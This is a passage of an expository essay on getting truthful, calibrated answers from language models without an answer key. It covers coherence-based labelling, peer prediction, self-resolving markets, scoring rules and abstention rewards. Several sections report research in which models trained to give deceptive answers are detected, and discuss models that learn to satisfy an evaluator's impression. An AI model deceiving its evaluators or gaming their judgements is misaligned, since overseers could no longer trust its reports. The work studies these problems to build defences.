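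Real datasets have far too many possible labellings to try them all. The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled claims, removes any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower U, so it can get out of a bad starting point.

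Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from elsewhere. This table gives their accuracy, along with the best result CCS achieved on any layer of the network:

| Task | Labels supplied from outside | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
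| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The outside labels were correct answers for the mathematics and misconceptions tasks, and one person's judgement per item for the replies. Another task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people reached about 60%. The result suggests that a model can contain knowledge its evaluators cannot judge, and that ICM can bring it out. But ICM can find only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a better poem as one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

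### Reruns and harder tests

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the method. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on the helpfulness task. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search when accuracy peaked, but the method is meant for people who don't have one.

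They also found that the test for contradictions in the misconceptions task used the correct answers. Two replies to the same question had to get the same label if they were both true or both false. If the model correctly labeled one reply false, the rule might give it the correct labels for several others. This makes the 90.9% in the table a doubtful measure of what ICM can do without supervision.

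A much simpler procedure did nearly as well as correct labels. The model labels some claims, uses those labels as examples when labelling more, and removes contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Even a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of it, so much of the gain seems to come from showing the model what the task is. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods they tested gained little or collapsed. Yue and Vance's models also did nearly as well with their own majority votes as with correct labels, but only where those votes were a good guide to accuracy.

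Benchmarks like these are unusually easy because correctness is the feature of the claims most prominent to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tested CCS and the repeated labelling procedure, but not ICM itself. When prompts for the mathematics task mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On a set of political statements, nearly every method's labels followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

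They also mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as claims about what the government should do. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about as confident on both. They report in their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that repeated labelling eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such labels are coherent, so a developer without an answer key might not notice anything wrong.

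Coherence can even favour different answers to the same question. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict the majority opinion in different countries. With ICM's labels as examples, the model matched the survey results 71.7% of the time, against 71.2% with labels taken from the surveys. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent gave no improvement over asking the model directly. Coherence therefore matters a great deal in these methods, but here it picked out a country's viewpoint. If two countries disagree about whether the state should do more to reduce inequality, the coherent label will be "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

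In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing supervision comes from the text developers first trained the model on. In their theory, choosing coherent answers works when the expectations the model learned from that text are close to the process that generates the correct answers. Where the text repeats a misconception, the most coherent answers may repeat it too.

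### Peer prediction

Agreement between models offers a different check, because a mistake in one model may be missing from another. Simply rewarding agreement would encourage every model to give the most popular answer. Economists had already studied how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify, using methods called peer prediction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied one of these methods to language models:

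1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant acts as the source, whose answer earns the reward. Another acts as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert then reads the source's answer and makes a new estimate.
5. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).
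6. The participants exchange roles until each has been the source for the others, and the developers add up the scores.

The source earns points if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. An answer that the expert would have expected from everyone earns nothing, because it doesn't change the expert's prediction. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to predict an answer, not judge whether the answer is correct.

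Their incentive theorem, which comes from earlier work in economics, concerns participants who each have a private answer, and honesty means reporting that answer unchanged. It relies on the strong assumption that all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to every combination of private answers. According to the theorem, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward.

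This works because the source's private answer gives it a credence about what the target will say. If the source reports that answer honestly, the expert, who shares its prior, arrives at the same credence. If it reports something else, the source should generally expect the expert's estimate to score worse, because the expected logarithmic score is highest when the estimate matches the source's credence. Without a shared prior, an honest answer might lead the expert to a different estimate, and a lie might correct it. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result for models with different priors, in which honesty is nearly the best strategy if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

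The theorem bears on Christiano's argument that an honest reporter can at best tie with BAD, the model that chooses whichever answer will score best. Under its assumptions, if all the other models are honest, the honest answer has the best expected score, so BAD would give it too. But other equilibria exist. If every participant says "yes" to everything, the expert can predict this, so everyone scores zero, and nobody gains by being the only one to switch to honest answers. The theorem also doesn't cover participants that collude.

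### What 90% agreement earns

Suppose a developer asks two models many yes-or-no questions about gearboxes. Each model answers "yes" to half of them, the models agree on 90%, and the expert knows these figures. Before it sees the source's answer, the expert gives each of the target's two possible answers a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.9 to the source's answer and 0.1 to the opposite.

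When the models agree, the source earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. (A bit is the unit for logarithms to base 2.) When they disagree, it earns log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. Its expected score is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

If the source alone reversed all its answers, it would agree with the target only 10% of the time and average about −2.0 bits, so lying alone would greatly lower its score. If both models reversed all their answers, they would again agree 90% of the time and score the same 0.53 bits, so honest reporting is tied for best here.

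Suppose that both models are honest but learned to interpret vibrations from the same faulty manual, which swaps the descriptions of cracked and intact gears. Most of their answers are false, yet they still agree 90% of the time and earn 0.53 bits. A third model that had worked out the right rule, and therefore disagreed with them on 90% of the questions, would average −2.0 bits if the expert treated its answers like any other model's. If the expert learned that its answers were usually the opposite of its peers', the third model would earn 0.53 bits too, because its "no" would predict their "yes". The score measures how much an answer reveals about what other models will say, so a shared misconception can earn exactly as much as shared knowledge.

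### Small experts and strong models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions, withholding the correct answers from training. They first damaged a Llama model with 8 billion weights by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to pick better and worse answers, and trained the damaged model to prefer the better ones. The only expert had 135 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as the damaged model. Training on these preferences recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model, either the same small model or one with 7 billion weights.

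Peer prediction also distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, whereas model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the participants to witnesses. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, so a witness adds little, but a weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps much more than a dishonest one.

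The advantage disappears with larger experts. The researchers measured how closely each method's scores tracked whether answers were correct, using participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation:

| Weights in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
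| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong verdict tend to be low, so these figures are mainly useful for comparison. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it again requires a small answer key, and the expert that does best on those questions may not do best on the others.

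Average scores also tracked accuracy well across topics in mathematics, physics and biology, but hardly at all in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is discouraging for questions about Caesar. The training experiment used three honest participants and one deceptive one. When at least half of the participants were deceptive, the scores from a 7-billion-weight expert favoured deceptive answers. A 0.36-billion-weight expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

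### Independent errors

Agreement between models is evidence of truth only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If they make all their mistakes on the same questions, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one model's answer. If half of each model's mistakes come from a common source and the rest are independent, a shared answer is right about 86% of the time.

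Agreement between language models is weak evidence that an answer is true, because the models are unlikely to be independent. Developers train them on much the same writing, and Goel and colleagues found that their mistakes are growing more alike. Consistency within one model is even weaker evidence, since all its answers come from the same weights.

A developer can sometimes make models' errors more independent by giving them different evidence. For example, she might give one model a gearbox's vibration readings and another its temperature readings, then ask each whether the gear is cracked. If both answers are "yes", a loose vibration sensor cannot explain the agreement. Hacking's argument from microscopes depends on the same kind of independence. The developer has no separate evidence to give the models about Caesar's heartbeat, so any agreement can come only from their tendencies or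 the texts they were trained on.

### Coherence as truth

The coherence theory, which Russell attacked with his example of Bishop Stubbs, holds that truth is coherence. A developer who accepted this could aim training at coherence itself, whereas the researchers above use coherence as a signal of truth and check it against correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues' proof closely parallels Russell's objection. Countless ways of sorting questions into "yes" and "no" satisfy the CCS loss perfectly, and most of them have nothing to do with the truth.

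Coherentists can reply that the system of statements must be built from beliefs people hold, not just any consistent story. ICM has a similar restriction, because it looks for labels that are coherent according to a model trained on human writing. This rules out most arbitrary ways of sorting, but it makes the answer depend on whose writing the model learned from. If everyone believed the faulty manual, the coherent answers about gearboxes would match it.

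*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* connects these methods to reflective equilibrium, an idea developed by the American philosopher John Rawls. A person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. This is usually an account of when beliefs are justified, so she can reach equilibrium and still be wrong. That suits the developer better than a coherence theory of truth. Suppose her models all give the answer that a gear is cracked, and she opens the gearbox and finds the gear sound. A coherentist about truth can say that her discovery belongs in the system and that the earlier answers no longer fit. But the developer, like the evaluator who finds glass in the vault, will say that those answers were wrong from the start.

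## Rewarding truth and rewarding justified confidence

If the model says a gear is cracked, and the developer opens the gearbox and finds the gear intact, she will mark the answer wrong. But suppose the model had said the gear was cracked with 70% probability, and 70% of gearboxes that vibrate this way do have a cracked gear. Then the evidence supported the probability it gave, and she has no reason to fault its judgement. So she could train the model to give either the true answer or the probability that its evidence supports. One scoring method can reward both if somebody eventually opens the gearbox, but otherwise she needs a substitute for the outcome.

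### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an actual outcome into a penalty. The best-known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If the model outputs a probability q that the gear is cracked, its penalty is (a − q)², where a is 1 if the gear is cracked and 0 if it is sound.

Suppose the model's real credence is p. It expects to pay (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is

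p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the reported probability q, and the squared difference is zero only when q = p, so the best report is the model's real credence. At a credence of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between a and q, a model with a credence of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training would teach it to report certainty it does not have.

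Where outcomes arrive, rewarding truth is compatible with rewarding justified confidence, because the developer scores the model against the truth and the model does best by reporting its credence. The Brier score also rewards better evidence. Suppose a second model uses temperature readings to sort the same gearboxes into two groups, assigning 0.9 to three quarters of them and 0.1 to the rest. Its average penalty is 0.09, against 0.21 for a model that assigns 0.7 every time, although both models' probabilities match the frequencies exactly.

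A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual credence, even if its evidence supports a different one. If a model is 90% confident when it should be 70% confident, reporting 0.9 gives the best expected score by its own estimate. Over many gearboxes, though, its average penalty will be 0.25 instead of the 0.21 it would get by reporting 0.7, so repeated training pushes its reports towards 0.7. This correction needs many outcomes, because on a single gearbox with a cracked gear, 0.9 would score better than 0.7.

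### Training models to state their confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

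Some proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier score here. With a logarithmic rule, for example, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer and says so expects a reward of about −0.19, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed some or all of the information needed to answer. They measured calibration error by grouping answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions of the same kind, the error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with the added Brier term. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions that the model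 had not trained on, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21.

Calibration therefore carried over only partly to new kinds of question. A model with an error of 0.21 might assign 80% confidence to answers that are right 59% of the time. As with accuracy, a developer can measure this error on sealed gearboxes only by opening a sample, and cannot measure it on questions about Caesar's heartbeat because there is no sample to check.

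Nobody can check a forecast when a model makes it, but the outcome later settles it. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model could search the web, but filters removed material published after each question's cutoff date. The reward was based on the Brier score, so training still depended on knowing how each question turned out. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The model finished ahead of four larger models, although it beat Claude Opus 4.5 only narrowly, scoring 0.254 to 0.256 (lower is better) on 265 questions.

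### When no outcome arrives

If the factory melts the gear down without opening the gearbox, the developer has no value for a, so she uses the evaluator's credence of 0.4 instead. The penalty becomes (0.4 − q)², and the best report is 0.4, whatever evidence the model has. A model that has processed an X-ray of the gear and assigns a 95% probability to a crack gets a penalty of 0.30 for reporting 0.95 and no penalty for reporting 0.4.

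The same thing happens if the evaluator gives verdicts instead of probabilities. If there is a 40% chance that she will say "cracked", the expected penalty is (q − 0.4)² + 0.24, which is again lowest at 0.4. The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits the model's credence about her verdict. Training on it would produce a version of Christiano's evaluator-simulator that states probabilities.

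A model that is unsure of the evaluator's credence should report the average of the credences she might have. If 0.2 and 0.6 seem equally likely, it should report 0.4. The developer could therefore look for a reference whose credence the model expects, on average, to match its own.

### Markets that resolve on a later forecast

In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event, and the price serves as a forecast. The bets normally pay out when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that pays out without one:

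1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has some private information, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs, as measured against the reference.

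A forecaster who moves the forecast from q₀ to q receives r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)), where r is the reference. If the market stands at 0.5, a forecaster whose credence is 0.7 and who expects the reference to average 0.7 expects to earn 0.12, with base-2 logarithms, by reporting 0.7 and nothing by repeating 0.5. If he reports 0.9 and the reference still averages 0.7, he expects to lose 0.10.

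He has a reason to expect 0.7. If he reports honestly and later forecasters believe him, the last one knows everything he knows and more. Her extra information may raise or lower her credence, but he can't predict which way it will move on average. If he could, he would already have changed his own credence.

Agreement earns a larger reward when both forecasts are close to certainty, so he may want to exaggerate in order to make later forecasts more extreme too. Hiding his forecast from the last forecaster removes that temptation but gives him a reason to report less confidence than he has. Suppose cracked and sound gears are equally common, and each forecaster has an independent reading that is right 70% of the time. If his reading indicates a crack, his credence is 0.7. The last forecaster can't see his report and has one reading of her own, so her credence will be either 0.7 or 0.3. He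 expects it to average about 0.53, so that is his best report. If she has ten such readings, his best report is about 0.65, and it approaches 0.7 as she gets more.

Srinivasan and colleagues use this effect in their design. When enough informed people forecast after a given forecaster, their information outweighs his influence on the reference, and the reference becomes a good stand-in for the truth. They prove that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and share a prior, that their private information is independent given the truth, and that each forecaster's information is at least slightly informative.

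For a sealed gearbox, a developer might roughly meet these conditions by giving each forecaster different readings. Language models that learned from the same faulty manual would not meet them, because they would make the same mistakes. Nobody has private information about Caesar's heartbeat, so every forecaster would repeat the same base rate, and all the payments would be zero because nobody would improve on the previous forecast. Forecasters who had evidence but all agreed to repeat one number would also earn zero, so the developer could not tell from the payments whether the forecasters lacked evidence or had agreed on a number.

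The last forecast resembles a small, practical version of Peirce's end of inquiry, since whoever makes it has seen more evidence than the person being scored. It also shares his difficulty with lost facts, because adding forecasters helps only if there is something left for them to find out.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical about the approach. It calls the name a misnomer because forecasters deal only with an automated market maker, which makes the design a form of peer prediction. It also considers ordinary markets that pay out on their own closing price. Researchers once used this method for a market on whether scientific results would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had believed they were betting on the replications. If they had known that the payout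 depended only on the closing price, the review argues, the price would have been a bubble, with nothing outside the market to give it a value.

This objection is weaker against the 2023 design, since forecasters who expect each other to be honest have a proven incentive to be honest themselves. But the proof doesn't show that real forecasters, or models, would settle on the honest equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues report mixed results from tests of related methods and call for experiments on their own method.

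### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Developers can also reward a model for abstaining when it is unsure, without asking it for probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the usual way of grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

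They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. At credence p, a model that answers expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose 1 point by answering, while one that is 95% sure expects to gain 0.5. (For t = 0.75 the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

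*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests a version of this proposal with the same incentive, in which abstaining earns t points and a mistake earns nothing. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 4,326 factual questions with the scoring stated in the prompt. They abstained more often when t was higher, but not often enough. When the researchers rescaled the scores so that each mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

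The same experiment shows why developers may not want a more cautious model. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the same method raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52, although nobody had told the model about the penalty.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used such a reward in training. A right answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which puts the threshold at t = 0.5, the same as in Yue and Vance's experiments. The algorithm sampled several responses to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, it reinforced the abstentions, and in a group that also had right answers, it tended to discourage them. This table gives the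 results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one benchmark, where the model could consult retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The reward for abstaining halved wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. However, the improvement is limited to the threshold the researchers chose. If each mistake were penalized 9 points, the best model in the table would still score far below one that always abstained. Averaged over four benchmarks without retrieved documents, accuracy was about the same as before training (31.0% against 32.1%), while wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

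Stating a credence is more flexible than abstaining, because each user can apply her own threshold. A 60% chance of being right is enough for someone guessing what an acronym means, but not for someone asking how many people a lift can carry. A user who is told only "I don't know" can't tell whether the model's credence was 0.51 or 0.89.

Sometimes, however, a user cares only about which answers to trust first. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for ranking answers this way. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user choose among its answers. A model that assigns 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its scores rank every right answer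 above every wrong one.

The method ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked answers more weight. In a batch of five, the most confident answer earns about +2.28 if right and −2.28 if wrong, while the least confident earns or loses only 0.2. This reportedly gives a substantially better trade-off between answering many questions and making few mistakes than training for calibration, including on kinds of question outside the training data. But a reward that depends only on rank gives a model no particular reason to say 0.7 instead of 0.9 when the order stays the same. This matters little if someone can later count the mistakes among the top-ranked answers, but if nobody can, the user has only the stated probability to rely on.

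The wording of an answer can mislead even if the probability behind it is accurate. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states all 50 flatly. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a reader who believes every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling suggests plain assertions above 90% confidence, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below that. Training only the probability may leave the wording as confident as before.

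These abstention rewards require somebody to know which answers are wrong. If an evaluator judges answers about a sealed gearbox by impression, the model earns the most reward by answering whenever the chance that she will *accept* its answer exceeds t. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are "inherently unanswerable", and that models can abstain on them. A developer could train a model to do this without an answer key by penalising every definite answer about Caesar's heart. But she would be rewarding her own judgement that the question is unanswerable, and the model might also abstain on questions it could answer, as Llama did with the capitals of former states.

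### Misleading evidence and better-informed models

Suppose nobody ever noticed that the town's laboratory had swapped two bottles and missed the lead in its water. If 98% of towns with such a laboratory report do have safe water, the evidence supports a credence of 0.98 that this town's water is safe, even though it isn't. If the truth came out, that justified credence would receive a Brier penalty of 0.96, while a baseless credence of 0.3 would receive only 0.09.

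Over many towns the order reverses, with an average penalty of about 0.02 for reporting 0.98 and about 0.48 for reporting 0.3. Scoring against the truth therefore favours justified credences in the long run, although it can favour a reckless guess in a particular case. To mark this one answer fairly, a developer would have to judge it by the evidence instead of by the actual state of the water.

She can sometimes do this even when she can't find out the truth, which is an advantage of aiming at justified confidence. Nobody can check whether the number of dinosaurs was odd, even with a precise definition of "dinosaur", but anyone can see that no evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in "odd". She can mark that answer down and accept 0.5 without knowing the number. For Caesar's heartbeat, she could ask how often healthy men's hearts skip a beat in the time it takes to cross a small river, and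 expect a credence near that frequency.

But the engineer has to decide whose evidence counts. Suppose the model has read a file about the swapped bottles that she has not seen. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.98, and the model's supports one close to 0. If the target were the credence her evidence supports, the model would be right to say 0.98 and leave out the file. The target therefore has to be the credence the model's evidence supports. She can check that credence here only because the model can show her the file.

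Other evidence is harder to show. A model that has processed a million vibration recordings may be 95% sure that a gearbox is cracked and have nothing to cite except that such patterns have usually meant a crack. Christiano's programmer, who feels that some code will be hard to maintain, is in the same position. An evaluator who scores how well the model justifies its 95% will reward whatever justification she finds persuasive, and a model could learn to supply one. She could instead check how often the model was right when it was 95% sure about gearboxes that somebody opened, but then she is relying on calibration to carry over from checked questions to unchecked ones. So aiming at justified confidence helps most with lost facts, where the model knows no more than she does, and helps less where the model is better informed.

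### Credence in a question with no answer

For the shade midway between red and orange, an epistemicist has credences in "red" and "not red" that add up to 1, perhaps 0.5 each. Hartry Field proposed in 2000 that someone who thinks a question has no answer should instead have low credence in both "yes" and "no", adding up to less than 1. If she is sure there is no fact of the matter, both should be about 0.

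A score that takes only one number cannot record this attitude, since it would treat a credence of 0 in "red" as certainty that the shade is not red. The developer could instead ask for a credence in each answer and add up the two Brier penalties. The total depends on whether exactly one of the answers is true or neither is:

| Credence in "yes" and in "no" | Penalty if exactly one is true | Penalty if neither is true |
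|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

If exactly one answer is true, Field's low credences always get a larger penalty than 0.5 and 0.5. If neither is true, they get a smaller one. A model that is 60% sure that there is an answer, and has no idea which, does best by reporting 0.3 and 0.3, for an expected penalty of 0.42. The remaining 0.4 is its credence that there is no answer. Unlike "I don't know", such a report can distinguish the dinosaur question, which gets 0.5 and 0.5 once somebody has defined "dinosaur" precisely, from the question about the shade, which gets lower credences.

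The developer must still choose a column. For the novelist's heroine, nearly everyone can agree that neither answer is true, so the developer can train a model to report 0 and 0 on such questions. For the shade, choosing a column means taking a side on vagueness. An epistemicist would use the first column, and a supervaluationist would use the second. The epistemicist doesn't need to know whether the shade is red, because each pair in the table gets the same penalty whichever answer is true.

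Some methods make this choice implicitly. When exactly one of the two answers is true, part of the penalty can be calculated without knowing which. This part is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences. For credences of 0 and 0 it is 0.5, which is the whole difference in penalty from credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The consistency term in contrast-consistent search is twice this quantity, so the method penalises Field's low credences on every question, including the one about the heroine.

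On Wright's view, nobody is entitled to use either column for the shade, and the developer might leave such questions unscored, as bookmakers do when they call off a bet. But if the model expects a score only when there turns out to be an answer, it should report the credences it would have if there were one. The model that was 60% sure there was an answer would say 0.5 and 0.5, and its report would no longer show its doubt about whether the question has an answer. The developer could ask about that doubt separately, but to score the reply she would need to know whether the shade has a definite colour.
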